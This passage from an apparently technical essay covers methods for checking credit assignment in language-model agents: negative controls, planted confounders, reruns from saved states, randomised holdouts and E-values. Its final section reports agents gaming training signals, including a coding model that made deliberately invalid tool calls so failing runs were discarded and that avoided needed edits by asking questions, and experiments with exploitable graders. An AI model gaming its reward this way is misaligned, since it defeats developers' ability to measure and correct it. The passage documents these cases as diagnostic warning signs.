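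For clarifying questions, a good control outcome would be whether an older agent that couldn't ask questions solved the same task last year. The new agent's question can't have affected that result. Suppose the older agent solved 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. It would then have solved 32% of the tasks on which the new agent asked and 68% of the rest. The −36-point gap shows the confounding even if nobody recorded difficulty.

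Subtracting the control's gap from the original one gives the right answer here, −26 + 36 = +10, but only because difficulty has the same influence on both outcomes. If the older agent had solved 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, the control gap would be −21 points, and subtracting it would give −5, which has the wrong sign. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* against assuming that the two biases are equal.

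They also point out that finding no bias proves little, because two opposing biases may have cancelled or the sample may have been too small to reveal a bias. Selection or measurement error can also make the test show a bias when there is no confounding. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large a gap still counts as null.

A control action is harder to find, because whatever a language model writes becomes part of its input and may affect what it does next. Once the model has submitted the code, the wording of its last message can't change the test results. But an apology in that message may reflect trouble late in the run, which had no influence on an earlier decision to ask a question. The wording would then fail the second condition and could raise a false alarm.

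*Split-door criterion* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2016) uses a control outcome to measure the effect of Amazon's recommendations. If visits to one product's page rise along with clicks from it to a recommended product, the recommendation may be responsible, or interest in both products may have risen at the same time. The control outcome is direct visits to the second product, for example from a search, which the recommendation can't have caused. The researchers therefore used only periods in which visits to the first page were unrelated to these direct visits. They estimate that 50% to 80% of the traffic credited to recommendations, depending on the type of product, would have happened anyway. The estimate assumes that every hidden cause of the clicks also affects direct visits.

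Even in a randomised experiment, a control outcome can show whether the treatment affected something it shouldn't have. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment that added sleep reminders to people's video feeds. More than 99% of the reminders came after the first video of a session, so the first video shouldn't have changed on the first day, and it didn't. The control was imperfect because the data held only each user's first 20 videos of the day, and many of those may have come from sessions after a reminder. That would make a false alarm more likely, so finding no change is still mildly reassuring.

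No published study seems to have used a negative control of this kind to check credit from an AI agent's recorded runs. But researchers have given agents placebo training signals. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes run-level and step-level credit according to a score for how critical each step is. Shuffling the scores among the steps of each run lowered success on ALFWorld's household tasks from 96.9% to 88.5%, so it matters which step gets which score. The shuffled version still did slightly better than run-level credit alone (85.9%) or step-level credit alone (84.6%), which suggests that part of the gain comes from mixing the two.

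*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a placebo test of an extra training task, in which an agent learned to produce certain target texts. The task raised the agent's success rate from 49.5% to 69.3%, but the rate reached 76.0% with shuffled targets and 73.4% with random words unrelated to the environment. The extra training helped, but the information in the targets apparently did not. Without the placebo, the researchers could easily have credited the information for the improvement. A placebo like this requires another training run.

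### Planting a common cause

A negative control tests a rule only where the true effect is zero, but a simulator can test it against other known effects. For the running example, a developer could set each task's difficulty by coin flip, show the result to the agent that produces the recorded runs, delete it from the log, and set the effect of asking to +10, 0 or −10 points. The pooled comparison would return −26, −36 and −46 points, respectively. These estimates are in the right order, but each is 36 points too low, so asking would appear harmful even when it helps. If the recording agent asked on 60% of hard tasks and 40% of easy ones, the error would shrink to 12 points. A good rule should return roughly the effect the developer set, however strong the confounding is.

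da Costa Cunha and colleagues built 11 environments with planted problems, including the hidden coin flips and hidden traits described earlier. Others add misleading features to a pole-balancing task. One of their methods removed at least 99.8% of the resulting loss, but it ignores the misleading features by construction, so the test says little about whether it could have found them.

A planted test also requires a definition of correct credit. In the problem with a skill branch and a luck branch, the last action on the luck branch has no effect and should get zero credit. Li, Lee and Bareinboim report that, of the methods they compared, only theirs and the ordinary advantage gave it zero. They also require the first action to get more credit on a successful skill run than on a successful luck run, and only their method met this requirement. The second requirement is debatable because, if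 later actions are random, both branches earn 0.5 on average, so equal credit for the two first actions correctly reflects their average effect.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, planted a failure that occurs only if two particular steps out of three both go wrong. Shapley values assigned these steps 0.44 and 0.45 of the blame and the third step almost none. The blame across all three steps added up to 0.909, compared with a correct total of 0.91. Redrawing one step at a time assigned more than the correct total because changing either step could prevent the failure.

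With language models, researchers have mostly planted flaws in the grader. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes arithmetic experiments in which the grader wrongly accepted any answer with a certain feature. When the feature was the word "python", true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A flaw that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the model gained too little from triggering it. These experiments test how training responds to a faulty grader, not whether a credit rule works under confounding. Nobody seems to have published a test that plants a hidden common cause in a language-model agent's recorded runs.

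The developer could show the recording agent a difficulty label, delete the label from the log, and compare the rule's estimate with the true effect, measured by forcing questions at random on the same tasks. This would be feasible, with some engineering and a few thousand runs. Passing would show only that the rule corrects for the confounder the developer planted, and the real agent may be responding to something else.

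### Swapping one action and rerunning

To test the rule on the agent's real decisions, a developer can save the state just before a step, then run the task from there several times with the original action and several times with a different one, letting the agent finish by itself each time. The difference in success rates is a causal effect, since the agent did not choose which action to take. If the rule gives high credit to steps where changing the action makes no difference, something is wrong with the rule.

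Rerunning the original action is essential, even though the outcome of the first run is already known. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) asked 13 language models to find the decisive mistake in each of 62 failed runs and replace it with a better action. The best model raised the agent's success rate by 51 points compared with rerunning the original action from the same step. When the researchers reran the agent from a random step and changed nothing, it still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without these reruns for comparison, a useless diagnosis would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

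Shah describes another form of the same problem. Redrawing an early, irrelevant step also redraws everything after it, including the step that caused the failure, so the irrelevant step appears to matter. Shah proposes blaming the latest step at which redrawing still clearly changes the result. Comparing against reruns that keep the original action also solves the problem, because both sets of runs redraw the later steps.

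Noise is a greater obstacle. In the largest test of this kind, *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), Haiyue Zhang took 172 steps from ALFWorld runs and tried the original action and four alternatives at each. Zhang ran 16 continuations from each action, then repeated the whole procedure, for a total of 27,520. The sizes of the effects matched fairly well between the two rounds (correlation 0.74), but their ranking matched much less (0.33). In the second round, only three of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero.

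With 16 continuations per action and a success rate near 50%, the estimated difference in success rate between two actions has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. A developer who wants to know whether asking a question raises the success rate by 10 points has to pool hundreds of steps where the agent could ask one.

Haiyue Zhang also tested whether credit scores help to choose where to intervene in 30 failed runs. Changing the action at the step with the lowest score raised the success rate by 8.5 points compared with rerunning the original action there. But it beat changing the action at a randomly chosen step by only 3.3 points, and the margin of error included zero. The improvement may therefore have come from trying several alternatives and keeping the best, rather than from the scores.

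Both sets of runs must start from the same files, databases, accounts and text in the agent's context, and must use the same model and settings. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that a text log isn't enough to restore hidden state or undo irreversible operations. Canale and Soulis avoid the problem with a simulated back office, in which they replay every earlier action and check that each response matches the record exactly. Live services are harder to restore, because prices and search results change and sent emails can't be undone. Shah leaves out tools with real side effects and warns that hosted models' outputs can vary even with randomness turned off.

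Two runs can also diverge so quickly that only their final outcomes are comparable. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's first choice from its list of options and reran the agent. At the next step, the two runs made the same choice only 28% of the time, and the similarity of their pages, measured by shared words, had fallen from 1 to 0.52.

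The same method works for information that an agent receives. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deleted one of ten search results, reran the agent from that point, and found that how useful a document was on its own did not predict its effect on the whole run. The paper attributes every later difference to the missing document, which is right only if the agent behaves the same way each time. Otherwise, the comparison also needs reruns with nothing deleted.

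The user is the hardest part of the state to restore, because someone who has answered a clarifying question can't forget it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which describes how the coding tool Cursor trains its model on live use, says that simulating the user's computer is much easier than simulating the user. A simulated user, like the one in SWE-Clar, makes reruns possible but may answer more patiently than a real one.

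### A randomised holdout

A developer who can't rerun the same user can compare many users instead. For a random part of the live traffic, a coin flip decides whether the agent asks a question. Difficulty, mood and other unrecorded factors will then be balanced between the two groups on average.

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard approximation for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, with n runs in each group:

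n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value z₁ = 1.960 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no effect, and z₂ = 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a rise from 50% to 60%:

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.1² = 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 385

The experiment therefore needs about 770 runs in total. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 388 per group. The required number of runs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a rise from 50% to 51% would take about 39,000 runs per group.

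If the developer knows each task's difficulty, comparing runs within each difficulty level removes some of the noise. In the running example, this reduces the number of runs needed per group from 385 to 244. Randomisation has already removed the bias, so the adjustment only improves precision. A developer who thinks questions help may prefer to withhold them from only 10% of users. Without the difficulty adjustment, that takes about 217 runs with no question and 1,955 with one. Fewer users go without questions, but the experiment needs nearly three times as many runs as an even split.

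Cursor tests new versions of its model in this way. Jackson and colleagues report that users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, but they give no sample sizes or margins of error. Such a test also compares whole versions of a model, so it can't show which action deserves the credit, which requires randomising the action itself.

A holdout can still mislead if the two groups affect each other. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) describes Tencent's test of a new way to adjust the scores that rank advertisements. Simulations and preliminary tests consistently gave positive results, but an experiment designed to limit interference between the groups found a strongly negative effect. A coding agent would face a similar problem if its frequent questions encouraged users to write vaguer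 requests. Randomising by user instead of by request would capture more of this change in behaviour, but not what users learn from one another.

*Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to show that several standard practices, including A/B testing, can introduce confounding by causing a system to ignore information that affected earlier recommendations. Similarly, if one version of an agent sees task difficulty and another doesn't, pooling their logged runs without recording the version could introduce confounding into later analysis.

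### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Sometimes a developer has only recorded runs and can't experiment. The usual checks on such data won't reveal a hidden cause, as Jeunen and London (2023) show formally in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*. One common check is that propensity weights average 1. In the running example, someone who can't see difficulty would estimate propensities of 50%. The resulting weights average exactly 1, but they leave the gap at −26 points.

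Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden cause, if one exists, would have to be to change the conclusion. If the cause has two levels and the action has the same effect at both, the error is the difference in how common one level is between runs with and without the action, multiplied by the difference in success rate between the levels. Two differences of 51 points would cancel a gap of 26 points, since 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.26. For difficulty, both differences are 60 points, which is more than enough. Two differences of 14 points would cancel a gap of 2 points.

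The E-value expresses the same idea in ratios. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula, where RR is the ratio of the two success rates:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Runs without a question succeed 0.68/0.42 = 1.62 times as often as runs with one, so E is 2.62. A hidden cause could explain the whole association if it were at least 2.62 times as common among runs without a question and made success at least 2.62 times as likely. Easy tasks are four times as common among those runs, and success on them is three to four times as likely, so task difficulty could explain the association, and the conclusion that questions reduce success is unreliable.

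*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* advises calculating the E-value for the edge of the confidence interval as well, which is 2.34 here. It also recommends naming possible confounders and comparing the E-value with the influence of measured causes. A large E-value is reassuring only if a confounder that strong is implausible.

Recommender systems and online businesses already use sensitivity analysis. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) describes its use at the travel site Booking.com, including a "robustness value" that measures how much of the variation in both the action and the outcome a hidden cause would have to explain to change the conclusion. *PUID* (2026) describes the Robust Deconfounder, which limits the hidden cause's assumed influence and trains a recommender to do well in the worst case within that limit. According to *PUID*, a single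 limit for everyone is too low for users with sparse data and too high for those with detailed profiles. There seem to be no published sensitivity analyses of credit for language-model agents, although the calculation takes only minutes.

### Warning signs during training

Some problems show up in the agent's behavior before anyone tests the rule. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) trained an agent on the simulated shopping site WebShop and scored each step separately. The untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored low and searches scored high. With a single baseline shared by all kinds of steps, the agent learned to browse more and buy less, although no run can succeed without a purchase. The remedy was to compare purchases only with other purchases.

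Cursor's model also began to avoid necessary edits. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Its rate of editing fell until the developers noticed and changed the reward. Asking did protect the reward, so a test that swapped the action and reran the task would have confirmed the credit given to asking, unless it also measured whether the user got working code.

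In another case, the developers had discarded runs with invalid tool calls. The model learned to make an invalid call when a run was likely to fail, so that the failure wouldn't count against it. Counting those runs as failures fixed the problem.

| Warning sign | Likely error | Check that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| An action's credit changes sign when the comparison covers only runs of the same task | Confounding by the task | Null test, then a swap at a saved state |
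| An action with no effect keeps its credit as runs accumulate | Confounding, or a baseline that depends on the action | Negative control, then a simulation with a planted cause |
| An action's credit changes sign from batch to batch | Chance | A holdout with the sample size fixed in advance |
| Shuffled scores or random rewards work as well as real ones | The gain comes from the training procedure | Placebo training on several kinds of model |
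| A necessary action becomes rare | A baseline that mixes different kinds of step, or a reward that penalises trying | A swap at a saved state, scored by the final result |
| The agent produces more runs of a kind that the trainer discards | Selection by outcome | Count the discarded runs as failures and recalculate the credit |
| Reward rises but users are no more satisfied | The measure is wrong | A holdout that measures something outside the reward |
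| An action helps in reruns, but an agent that always takes it does worse after release | People respond to the policy | A holdout that randomises whole users or periods |
| The agent fails when it starts from an unusual state | Policy confounding | Test runs that start away from the usual path |
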